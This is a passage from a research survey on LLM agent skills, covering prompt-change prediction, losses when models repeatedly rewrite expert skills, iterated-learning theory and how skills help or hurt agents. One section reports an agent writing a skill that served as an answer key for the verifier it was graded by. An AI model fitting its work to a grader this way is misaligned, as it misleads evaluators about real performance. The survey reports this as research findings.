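| Introspection | finding advice that the model doesn't need | none in these studies, so the link is by analogy |
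| Unaided correction | finding errors in a draft | direct but mixed: plain revision roughly doubled scores in SkillEval's test, while self-feedback added 0.6 points in SkillLearnBench |
| Fair comparison | choosing between one's own skill and another's | suggestive: the SkillLens pairs described above |

The experiment in which a model repeatedly rewrites an expert's skill adds further direct evidence on unaided correction.

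### Predicting what a change to the prompt will do

A skill is, in effect, an addition to the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the effect of smaller prompt changes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B was given a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names suggested an upper and a lower limit, but the function doesn't use them that way.

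In the same program, the researchers also added a comment that correctly explained what each parameter does. Gemma still gave the wrong range about 73% of the time, compared with 87% without the comment. A skill author might well expect such an explanation to solve the problem.

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline that finds unexpected behaviour of this kind, edits the prompt and samples new responses. Each edit gives a claim with a known answer, for instance that renaming the parameters changes how often the mistake occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved it by at most 15. The researchers discarded the cases in between. The false claims are still plausible, because an investigating model had selected each edit as promising.

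Three outside models then read a transcript of the original behaviour and estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. Their AUROC score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79, where guessing would score 0.50. Opus correctly judged 73% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 74% of those that did not.

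This is far better than the 46.4% that GPT-5.4 scored on pairs of skills, and several differences between the tests could account for it. The edits had either a very large effect or almost none, whereas the two skills in most pairs differed by a few points. An edit usually changed one thing, and filters removed cases where it changed several or where the behaviour was unstable, while a skill contains many instructions that an agent applies over many steps. The predictors also saw how the target had behaved before the edit, but the skill judge saw only the two documents and one sentence about the domain. The judge might do better if it also saw a few trajectories of the agent working without a skill, though nobody has tested this in the studies described here.

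Judging a prompt by its meaning can also miss things that affect accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) moved the task instruction within the prompt without changing its content. Accuracy fell for all five main models on two short-text classification tests, in one case by 47 points. The same move changed accuracy by about 6 points at most on two reasoning benchmarks, so the finding may not apply to long agent tasks.

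#### Predictions about oneself

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to predict their own behaviour. In one test, the prompt contained a hint, which was either a user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a cue in an exam question, such as a professor's supposed answer. They showed the model its own response and asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The hint had changed the answer in half of the cases. The table shows how often each predictor answered yes.

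| Target and predictor | Opinion: hint mattered | Opinion: it did not | Exam cue: hint mattered | Exam cue: it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B about itself | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The same after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B about itself | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| The same after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

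Without training, the small model answered yes almost every time and the large one almost never did, so their answers were of little use. Training on about 37,000 to 40,000 claims from the pipeline, none of them about planted hints, improved both models. On new ordinary claims, they came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC. Models can evidently learn to predict the effects of prompt changes from measured examples, and a similar approach might work for skills.

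The improvement doesn't appear to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder's comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each on the same number of claims about itself and about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues (2026) had found privileged access with the same two models in a test limited to hints, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. A model that writes a skill may therefore have no special advantage in predicting how it will use that skill.

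A developer might also ask a model why its skill should help, and use the reasons to judge the skill. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, models that hadn't been trained to explain their own behaviour gave explanations that did not help other models predict the effects of edits. Explanations from trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations help people and LLM judges, but the benefit depends on the evaluator and on how researchers construct the changed questions. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately collected unusual behaviour, which may be harder to explain.

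Models also have trouble designing a change that will have a chosen effect on their own answers, which is closer to the task of writing a skill. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) had models rewrite a problem so that their answer would become a given number, then solve the rewritten version. They often missed the target, and the result depended heavily on whether the original answer and the rewriting instruction were still in the context. A model that checks a skill in the same session where it wrote the skill may therefore get a different result from a fresh agent that has only the document. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also found models unreliable at naming changes that would flip their answers.

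#### Forecasts and outputs

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model predicts the median gain of a single run from the experiment's full plan and any results from earlier experiments. It must separate conclusions drawn from past results from those based on reasoning about the mechanism, and name the main uncertainty. A model could forecast a skill's effect in the same way, using a plan that includes the target, tasks and harness, along with the measured effects of earlier skills.

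A judge can also evaluate prompts by the answers they produce instead of their wording. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), a judge compares a model's answers under two different prompts. On most reasoning tasks, it reliably picked the more accurate prompt when only that prompt had led to a correct answer. It was inconsistent on a few tasks, including one about geometric shapes, and choosing prompts this way worked worse there. The method needs no answer key, but someone has to run both prompts first.

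## What happens when a model rewrites an expert's skill without feedback

A skill that works well may still need changes because its tools get new versions, a team wants to use it with another model, or someone needs a shorter document. Developers often leave this work to a model without any tests to check the result. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues had six models repeatedly rewrite expert skills this way, and all six ended up doing worse with their own versions than with the originals.

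### Thirty rewrites

Each model received a skill, a one-sentence description of its topic, a target length, and an instruction to identify problems and improve the text. It saw no tasks, results or verdicts. It then rewrote its latest version in the same way, for thirty rounds in all. Agents built on the same model used the skills from rounds 1, 5, 10 and 30. This pairing gave rewriting a fair chance, because a model might be good at adapting a document for its own use.

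The agents attempted the 87 SkillsBench tasks, where they decide whether to open the skill. Most of these tasks come with several skills, so another model first picked the most relevant one for each task. In the other two benchmarks, the model receives the full skill in its prompt and gives a single answer. LogicBench has 760 questions on logical reasoning, and MedCalc-Bench has 1,100 that require a medical calculation from a patient's notes.

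The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Average accuracy on LogicBench fell from 86.2% to 71.4% after thirty rewrites, about what the models scored with no skill. Accuracy on MedCalc-Bench also fell over thirty rewrites, from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored with no skill. The SkillsBench test had no condition without a skill, so it's unclear how much the rewritten skills still helped there.

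The table shows the SkillsBench results for each model. The last two columns give the share of the expert's content that remained after thirty rewrites, one for content the model also tends to write unprompted and one for content it doesn't.

| Model | Change after 1 rewrite | Change after 30 | Kept: content the model never writes itself | Kept: content it always writes itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
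| GPT-5.6-Luna | −11.5 | −23.0 | 10% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | −8.0 | −12.6 | 7% | 81% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | +2.3 | −11.5 | 32% | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | −9.2 | −17.2 | 21% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −2.3 | −12.6 | 37% | 82% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | −13.8 | −10.3 | 6% | 75% |

The changes for individual models are rough because each agent attempted each task only once per version. MiMo's gain after the first rewrite, for example, amounts to two tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's loss of 23.0 points shrank to 13.2 when Guo and colleagues ran the benchmark 16 times with each version. Using 13.2 would lower the six-model average loss from 14.6 to about 13 points.

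Luna did worse with the rewritten skills than with the originals in all 16 runs of the benchmark, and GPT-6.1-Sol did worse in all four of its runs. Over 16 attempts per task, Luna solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skill but never with the rewritten one, while the reverse happened on only two tasks.

There was also no sign that a model's rewrite suited that model in particular. Luna and Sol both did slightly better with Luna's round-30 skills than with Sol's. All four combinations of model and rewritten skills scored below the original skills.

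### What the model would have written anyway

To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues estimated each model's prior for each skill. The model wrote ten skills from the same one-sentence topic, with the same target length, but without seeing the expert's document. The researchers then measured how far any version *s* of the skill was from these ten:

distance(s) = average distance from s to the ten self-written skills / average distance between two of the ten

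The underlying distance compares the words in two documents, giving more weight to distinctive ones such as command names. A result of 1 means that *s* is as close to the self-written skills as they are to one another. The experts' skills averaged 1.37. The rewrites averaged 1.19 after five rounds and 1.22 after thirty, so after thirty rounds they had moved about 40% of the way towards the self-written skills and were no closer than after five.

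The pass rate kept falling after the distance had levelled off. Comparing whole documents can miss the loss of a single crucial line, so Guo and colleagues split every expert skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and code blocks, and tracked each one. The SkillsBench skills contained 6,605 items. GPT-5.6-Luna judged how many of the ten self-written skills stated each item, and whether each rewrite kept the item's full meaning. An item that none of the ten stated counts as outside the prior.

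In the invoice example, a model might write ten skills of its own and include the advice to reopen the saved file in all of them, but never the advice to write numbers instead of formulas. The advice about numbers would then be outside the prior, although it's what lets the agent pass.

Averaged over models and benchmarks, 23.1% of the items outside the prior remained after thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills. The gap appeared for every model on every benchmark and was already visible after the first rewrite. Repeating the whole process twice more with five of the models on LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench gave the same result each time.

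Lost items from outside the model's prior seldom came back. On SkillsBench, 6% of those lost in the first rewrite were present again after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. Using a different model for the rewriting would probably not help much, because more than a quarter of the SkillsBench items were outside the prior of all six models.

A model may know about an item that is outside the prior. For example, it may know which probability distribution US hydrologists use for floods but not mention it when asked for a general skill on flood risk. The ten samples measure what a model tends to write, which is also what matters when it rewrites a skill.

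Guo and colleagues didn't ask the models to rate the different versions, but each version was a model's attempt to fix problems, as it had been told to do. The model would probably have rated its version as an improvement, since most of the lost content was content it wouldn't have included itself. A model can therefore rate a revision as better even when the revision has lost what made the original useful.

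### Putting the lost content back

The selective loss and the lower pass rates could still have separate causes. Guo and colleagues tested this by putting lost items back into the round-30 skills. They first removed passages that contained a weakened or altered version of a lost item, so the skill wouldn't contradict itself. They then made three versions of each skill: one with the lost items that were outside the prior restored, one with the other lost items restored, and one with both. The table gives average pass rates in percent.

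| Benchmark | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Other items restored | Outside-prior items restored | All restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench | 86.2 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

Restoring the lost items from outside the prior recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. But the published loss rates imply that there were about 1.8 times as many of them, so by this measure each one recovered only slightly more on average than the others.

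Repeated runs with two of the models give stronger evidence. Restoring the outside-prior items raised the pass rate by 10.4 points for Luna and 7.9 for Sol, while restoring the other items raised it by 3.2 and 2.9. The outside-prior items produced about three times the gain, though there were roughly 1.6 times as many of them.

Another experiment controlled for length by deleting the same number of words from the original skills in each of two conditions. Deleting only outside-prior items lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average for Luna and Sol, while deleting only other items raised it by 0.6 points. These are single runs, and Luna's pass rate with an unchanged skill has a standard deviation of about four points, so the difference could be due to chance.

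The contrast is clearest on τ²-bench, where an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's written policy. Thirty rewrites of the policies reduced Luna's pass rate from 64.0% to 25.6%, and Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost rules that a model couldn't infer from general knowledge raised the rates to 48.2% for Luna and 37.8% for Sol. Restoring the other lost items made almost no difference. Many company rules are arbitrary, so a sensible substitute may be wrong.

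Together, these experiments show that losing outside-prior content causes much of the decline, but not all of it. Even with every lost item restored, skills scored about 4 to 6 points below the originals on the three main benchmarks. The restored skills still contained most of what the models had added over thirty rounds, and some of it may have been harmful.

### Marking the expert's content

If a skill is valuable largely for content the model wouldn't write, an agent may also overlook that content when it uses the skill. Guo and colleagues designed SkillDiff to prevent this. It finds the outside-prior items in the same way as before and puts a bold tag in front of each one, without changing the expert's wording. It also adds a note at the top with an instruction to copy the tagged items unchanged into the agent's plan.

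SkillDiff raised the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 4.8 points over the unmarked skill. All six models improved, which would happen about once in 64 experiments if the tags had no effect. The size of the gain is less certain because Luna gained 12.6 points while the other five averaged 3.2, and Qwen3.8-Flash's gain of 1.1 points amounts to a single task.

The comparison also doesn't show why the method works. A reminder to follow the skill closely might have helped no matter which items were tagged. A control with the same note and the same number of tags, placed on random items, would show whether the selection matters. It would be worth running because the selection takes most of the compute. SkillDiff needs ten self-written skills and ten calls to the judge for every skill and model.

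### Why rewriting drifts towards the prior

Long before models wrote skills, researchers predicted this kind of drift in studies of *iterated learning*, where each learner learns from the previous learner's output, as when a language passes from one generation to the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends.

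Suppose every learner starts with the same prior p(h), which gives the probability of each hypothesis h before any data. After seeing data d, the learner updates it by Bayes's rule:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

The learner draws a hypothesis at random with these probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Now suppose that at some point in the chain the hypotheses follow the prior. The data they produce then follow p(d), and the probability that the next learner chooses h is

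Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h), summed over all possible data d

The next learner's hypotheses also follow the prior, so once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain reaches the prior from any starting point, provided that it can't get stuck on any hypothesis. The original data therefore have no influence in the long run.

A simpler version of the idea covers only one item in a skill. Let *a* be the chance that a rewrite drops the item and *b* the chance that a rewrite restores it when it is missing. After many rounds, the chance that the skill contains the item is b / (a + b), whether or not the item is useful. With invented numbers, an item with *a* at 10% and *b* at 1% ends up in about 9% of skills, while a familiar item with *a* at 5% and *b* at 45% ends up in 90%.

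The theory predicts that the text will drift toward the model's prior, but not that agents will do worse as a result. If the prior were better than the expert's document, the same drift would be an improvement.

Language models also don't fully meet the theory's assumptions. The result requires learners who choose hypotheses at random, with probabilities that match their beliefs. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between them. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines which of these two ways models choose. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to reveal what models assume, but cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. A model that rewrites a skill can also copy lines exactly. In the skill experiments, the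 distance stopped falling at about 1.2 instead of reaching 1, so thirty rounds didn't erase the expert's influence.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory to models trained on their own output. It cites a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training strengthens a model's existing biases if learning from context approximates Bayesian inference.

Some of the loss may be accidental, because models also lose content in edits that should preserve it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an account ledger into several files and merging it again. After 20 edits, even the three best models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Similar losses occur in the notes agents keep for themselves. *Agentic Context Engineering*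 (2025) describes a case in which a full rewrite reduced an agent's accumulated notes to a short summary, and performance dropped sharply. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), repeated updates removed useful details and introduced false rules, even though the models were working from correct solutions.

Careless editing may produce much the same pattern as a model's bias toward what it already knows. Carelessness alone should affect familiar and unfamiliar items about equally, but the model can restore a lost familiar item from its own knowledge in a later round, which it can't easily do for an expert's unusual detail.

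### How reliable the item labels are

The measurements of lost content depend on GPT-5.6-Luna judging whether two passages mean the same thing. Guo and colleagues had two other models repeat the judgments on 20 SkillsBench tasks. With Luna as judge, rewriting lost outside-prior items 49.5 percentage points more often than other items. The gap was 52.5 points with GPT-6.1-Sol and 40.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. In a control where the "rewritten" skill was an exact copy of the original, neither Luna nor Sol marked any items as lost.

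However, all three judges are language models, and they may be strict about the same items. A line full of exact values, for example, is easy to mark as missing from both a self-written skill and a rewrite. Shared strictness would create some link between the two labels even if rewriting treated all items alike. The exact copy can't rule this out because it contains no rewording. The restoration results are somewhat reassuring because items sorted by these labels had different effects on accuracy.

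The target length may also have increased the losses, because a model that added its own advice may have had to cut something else to stay near it. The GPT models could search the web while rewriting, which seems to have reduced their losses. On MedCalc-Bench, Luna's rewritten skills lowered its score by 4.3 points when it could search during rewriting and by 7.0 when it couldn't.

### When revision helps

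These results seem to conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who found that a single unaided revision roughly doubled average scores. The starting documents are a likely explanation for the difference. The skills that Han and colleagues revised scored well below average for complete workflows and for clear inputs and outputs, and a model can often fill such gaps from general knowledge. The number of rounds doesn't explain the difference, because even the first rewrite lowered the average in the study by Guo and colleagues.

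The expert skills already suited their tasks, so a rewrite had more room to make them worse. SkillsBench was built around skills that agents need, and LogicBench and MedCalc-Bench pair each question with a skill chosen to fit it. A model might improve a typical public skill, or at least harm it less.

Skills that a model wrote itself should change least when it rewrites them, because they contain little it didn't already know. Results in *SkillRevise* (2026) fit this expectation, though the model there also received test feedback. With model-written skills, the agent solved 35 of 86 tasks before three rounds of free rewriting and 33 after.

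Revision would therefore probably help when a skill omits information the model can supply, and hurt when the skill's value lies in details the model wouldn't produce on its own. Comparing the skill with a few that the model has written itself would roughly indicate which case applies. Nobody has yet tested this by putting weak and expert skills through the same rewriting procedure.

A model could also revise a skill with the outside-prior items locked, which Guo and colleagues suggest but haven't tried. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) takes a similar approach to shortening skills. It uses instructions to preserve chosen kinds of operational detail and automatically checks for missing code and terms.

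Locking would also preserve an expert's mistakes. In *SelfEvoSkill* (2026), a curated skill for anonymising papers rejected any result that kept less than 80% of the text, although the task allowed 60%. A model writing from the topic alone would be unlikely to include that threshold, so the comparison would mark it as valuable expert knowledge. The researchers found the error only when they checked the skill against the task and compared runs with and without it.

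## How a skill changes what an agent does

A skill can contain everything an expert would want in it and still not help. The agent may never open it, may follow a mistake in it, or may give up a better method of its own. Recorded runs include examples of all three. The same skill can also help one model a lot and another very little. Researchers disagree about why skills work. One large study attributes their benefit to the structure they give an agent's work, but much of the evidence, including some from that study, suggests that the information in them matters at least as much.

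### Skills that agents don't open or follow

Li and colleagues read a selection of SkillsBench runs to find out why self-generated skills had lowered accuracy. In ten of the twelve runs they audited from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned the generated skill. They chose runs with extreme differences between conditions, so this proportion isn't an estimate of how often this happens. Agents usually found the expert skills, which the harnesses present through their own discovery systems.

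In one of the Claude Code losses, the run ended while the agent was still writing its skill. The task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been instructed not to solve the task at that stage.

Agents also often leave popular public skills unread. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai et al., 2026) tested 30 of them for making presentations, posters, websites, charts and reports. In a sample of 100 tasks per agent, each with a relevant skill where the agent could find it, agents read the skill in about 48% of tasks on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 in only about 20%. When the task included an instruction to use the skill, the average rose to 94%, but agents still skipped some of its steps and sometimes did the opposite of what it recommended.

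Even with that instruction, Opus 4.6 read the skill in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, compared with over 95% of the presentation tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model opens a skill only when it predicts that the skill will help. If so, its choices were reasonable, because skills for charts and reports improved average quality by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale.

A large library makes it harder to find the right skill. Song and Wei report in *More Skills, Worse Agents* (2026) that performance fell by up to 21% when they expanded a small set of helpful skills to a library of 202. They attribute the loss partly to agents choosing the wrong skill more often and partly to the larger library taking up context.

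Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the *SoK* survey, found no such loss on SkillsBench in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. Average success was 36.4% with five candidate skills and 39.3% with 100. They also report that the correct skill's share of the skills agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but this figure may not measure actual use. With Gemini CLI and 100 candidates, agents were recorded as using the correct skill in about two-thirds of runs, yet it made up only 0.7% of the skills used on average. For both figures to reflect actual use, the agent would have had to use nearly all 100 skills in each of those runs. More likely, it listed the skills folder and the counting program treated every name as a skill in use.

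*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for giving models hand-made skills narrowly tailored to the task. This largely removes the problem of finding a suitable skill.

### Mistakes that agents follow

An agent that does open a skill may trust it too much. In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan in STL format, which stores coordinates without units. A generated skill included a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and a script that converted the units by a factor of 1,000. In both audited runs, the agent ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass wrong by about that factor, although every other step was correct. The expert's skill includes the opposite warning, not to assume millimetres or convert anything.

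Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier to also accept the millimetre reading. The same answer might pass today, so the example is weaker evidence of a factual error than it first seems. It still shows how much an agent's result can depend on one confidently worded line in a skill. The generated skill was specific, warned of a pitfall and supplied a working script, so a judge using the SkillLens criteria might well have rated it highly.

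A check on the result can limit the damage from a bad assumption. In a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the expert's skill compares several estimates. The generated skill instead uses a single script, whose range for plausible results was too wide to reject its own implausible output.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures systematically in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from two skill benchmarks, adding similar public skills to those the benchmarks supplied. They collected 125 cases in which the agent failed with a skill but passed the same task without it or with a similar skill.

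The skills were almost always relevant. In 86 of the 125 cases (69%), the agent left out or wrongly implemented something the task required, such as a field, a calculation or an output format. In another 24, it put its result in the wrong place, and in 13, the skill didn't suit the software environment.

An agent that passes a task half the time will often fail one run and pass another by chance. Dong and colleagues inspected each case by hand, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Because they collected only failures, their counts show which kinds of harm are common among harmful cases, but not how often skills cause harm.

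### Methods that displace better ones

Correct advice can also lower accuracy if the agent already has a better way to do the task. Average pass rates fell with expert skills on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks. Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill and found three recurring patterns:

| What went wrong | Example task | Skill effect | Fewer passes, out of 54 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
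| A heavy optimisation method crowded out a simpler one | adaptive cruise control | −5.6 | 3 |
| A generic recipe replaced the agent's stronger direct approach | sequencing exam blocks | −7.4 | 4 |
| The skill required a tool or format that the agent couldn't debug | custom detection of data theft with Suricata | −7.4 | 4 |

The losses are small. Each task has 54 runs per condition, from 18 configurations with three attempts each, and the largest drop is four runs. Some of the 87 tasks would show drops like these by chance even if no skill did any harm. The patterns are therefore better evidence of how a skill can interfere than of why these scores fell.

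A skill can slow an agent down with unnecessary work even when the agent succeeds. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent passed both with and without the skill but used more tokens and more time with it, and at least one of the two more than doubled. Excessive procedure explained 114 of these cases, including 67 with excessive checking and 30 with overly heavy construction steps. Extra text in the context explained only 46. Shortening a skill may therefore save little time and few tokens if it still includes instructions to run every test.

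Ying and colleagues describe a presentation skill that strictly limits how much can go on each slide. Presentations made with it scored higher for design than those made without a skill (3.52 against 3.20 out of 5) but lower for completeness and fidelity (4.24 against 4.54). The completeness and fidelity scores fell because agents had to leave out material when the source was dense. The limit is sensible for a talk but doesn't suit some of these tasks.

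### A success that may not carry over

Self-generated skills occasionally did better than expert ones. The clearest case in Li and colleagues' audit was a task to fix a web application's visual stability, where Claude Code scored 1.0 with its own skill and 0.0 with the expert's.

The agent had written its skill in the same environment where the verifier later graded the result. The skill named the application's faulty components, listed every element label that the verifier checks and gave an order for the repairs. Li and colleagues call it an answer key. The expert's skill offered general guidance and measurement tools, which might help with other applications. A test on this one task would favour the answer key, even though it would probably be useless for a different site.

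### The same skill with different agents

A skill's effect depends on the agent using it as well as the task. The spreadsheet skill that GPT-5.4-mini distilled from GPT-5.4's attempts helped all six models that Huang and colleagues tested, but the gains ranged from 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B.

Both of those models did better with this skill than with the one GPT-5.4-mini had distilled from their own attempts, so a skill drawn from a model's own attempts doesn't necessarily suit it best. The skill from their own attempts changed their accuracy by −2.7 and +5.5 points respectively.

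The effect of a skill also depends on the harness. On SkillsBench, the same expert skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 18.2 points in Claude Code but by 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in their makers' harnesses than in OpenHands, by about 4 and 6 points respectively.

Huang and colleagues read spreadsheet runs by two models to see how skills changed what the models did. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 often wrote formulas as its answer. With a skill, it more often calculated the result in Python and wrote the value to the sheet. It was also somewhat more likely to inspect the workbook first, keep its edits within a defined area and check the saved result. GPT-5.4 could already do all of this, so the skill mainly led it to choose a more reliable method.

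Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, changed its approach more. By default it tended to load a sheet as a table with pandas, a Python data library, and write the whole table back. With skills, it used openpyxl more often, a library that edits the workbook in place. Editing in place preserves the workbook's structure better, but it takes more steps and gives a weak model more chances to make a mistake. Qwen also inspected workbooks more often, but in some failed runs this only led to longer, more complicated reasoning.

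The analysis gives no counts, so it's unclear how common these changes were. Huang and colleagues chose Qwen as an example of a model that gets worse, but only one of its five skills in the main spreadsheet experiment lowered its accuracy, and only by 1.2 points. The added complexity may be a better explanation for Qwen's small gains than for any large loss.

These results suggest another reason why GPT-5.4 did so badly at picking the better of two skills when it wasn't told which model would use them. It had no information showing that one agent habitually writes formulas or that another struggles to edit a workbook in place. Advice is most useful when the agent can follow it but wouldn't do so unprompted, and a skill's text doesn't show whether either is true.

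### Structure or knowledge

Jiang and colleagues argue that skills help mainly by giving an agent a reliable procedure. They collected successful and failed runs by Codex and Gemini CLI on SkillsBench and two sets of command-line tasks. From each group of five runs, they made both a skill and a cleaned-up record of the steps, which they call workflow memory. Agents then attempted the same tasks with the skill, the workflow memory or neither.

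A language model compared 528 sets of three matched runs, one from each condition, and chose a label for how the skill had affected the agent. In 65.7% of cases it chose *procedural anchoring*, meaning that the skill supplied a usable procedure, order of steps or checklist. In only 4.5% it chose *knowledge injection*, meaning that the skill supplied domain knowledge the agent lacked.

In one example, an agent had to speed up the checkout of a web shop. The checkout needed a user record, some settings and a profile, and it could request the profile only once it had the user record. With workflow memory, the agent's code waited for both the user record and the settings before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The skill included advice to start each dependent request as soon as the data it needs arrives. With it, the agent cut the time to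 about 712 milliseconds and passed every test. This technique was almost certainly not new to a strong programming model, so the skill probably served as a reminder.

The labels also suggest that skills replace some failures with others. The table shows the share of all runs that received each label.

| Reason for failure | No skill | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the software environment | 5.3% | 0.2% |
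| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Faulty algorithm | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Checking the work without running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Running out of time | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |

Skills seem to help most with setup and formatting, and hardly at all when the agent uses the wrong algorithm. But part of the change in failure types may come from relabelling, because a run that fails due to a wrong format can also count as one in which the agent ignored its skill.

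#### Problems with the labels

The 65.7% figure is weak evidence that knowledge is unimportant. The skills came from the agent's own runs on the same tasks, so they were unlikely to contain much expert knowledge that the agent lacked. The judge also received at most the first 3,000 characters of each skill, and only the beginning and end of each run. A person checked how the researchers built the categories of success and failure, but did not check the labels for how skills worked.

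The judge labeled 10.4% of the runs without a skill as successes guided by a skill. Either those labels are wrong, or some of the baseline runs had access to other skills.

In the labelled sample, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with a skill and 59.1% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +8.0 points). The judge credited the skill with guiding 61.6% of the runs to success, but many of those runs would probably have succeeded without it. The sample uses one run per task and condition and seems to understate the benefit. Across all the published Codex runs, the success rate was 66.2% with a skill and 55.0% without one.

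#### Evidence for the importance of information

Experiments in the same study that don't depend on these labels suggest that a procedure helps only if it contains the right information. In all six combinations of harness and task set, skills from five successful runs raised the success rate, by about 11 to 29 points, and skills from five failed runs lowered it, by about 2 to 11 points. Both kinds of skill used the same template, with steps, common failures and checks.

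Jiang and colleagues also withheld information about which runs had succeeded. For Codex, with a mixture of successful and failed runs, the success rate was 69.1% using skills written with this information and 56.9% using skills written without it, barely above the 55.0% for no skill. Gemini CLI showed the same pattern on two of its three task sets. These results support the earlier suggestion that a skill writer benefits greatly from knowing how each attempt ended.

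A brief plan based only on the task instruction didn't help either. On 26 command-line tasks, Gemini CLI succeeded 47.7% of the time with the plan, 50.0% with neither a plan nor a skill, and 79.2% with a skill written from successful runs. The last figure may be inflated because those runs came from the same tasks. The skill writer was told to leave out task-specific paths and data, but a skill could still reveal which approach works.

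Skills written by experts give stronger evidence that a skill can help by supplying knowledge the agent lacks. In one SkillsBench task, agents must analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. No agent succeeded without a skill, but agents passed 68.5% of the time with one that explained where to find the filings, how they are structured and how to compare quarters.

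Gains also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Agents had similar baselines in these fields, between 38% and 46%, so room for improvement doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that models have seen less of the specialised procedures in some fields during training. The experiment on rewriting expert skills is consistent with this, since restoring content that the model wouldn't have written itself recovered more accuracy than restoring familiar content.

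OpenSkillEval allows a rough comparison of strict instructions with supplied material. Six of its skills for visual work received the highest rating for strictness. On a five-point scale, work done with the three that had many templates and design references scored 0.02 to 0.23 points higher than work done without a skill. Work done with the other three, which had few such materials, scored 0.04 to 0.28 points lower. The differences are small and come from only six skills, so they don't settle the question, but strict rules alone didn't improve the work.

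#### Why both can be right

The way information is structured still makes a difference. Codex had a success rate of 53.0% with workflow memory and 66.2% with skills drawn from the same runs. In the labelled sample, agents with workflow memory ran out of time in 10.6% of runs, perhaps because the records included long explorations and failed attempts.

The distinction between procedure and knowledge is also less clear than the labels imply. "Calculate the total in Python and write the value" is a step in a procedure. GPT-5.4 could already do this, but it lacked the information that the test environment doesn't recalculate formulas. The flood-risk skill includes a step for fitting a distribution, which is useful because it names the distribution. A judge who has to choose one label could call either skill a procedure, even if the skill would be of little use without the fact it contains.

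## How to measure a skill's effect without being misled

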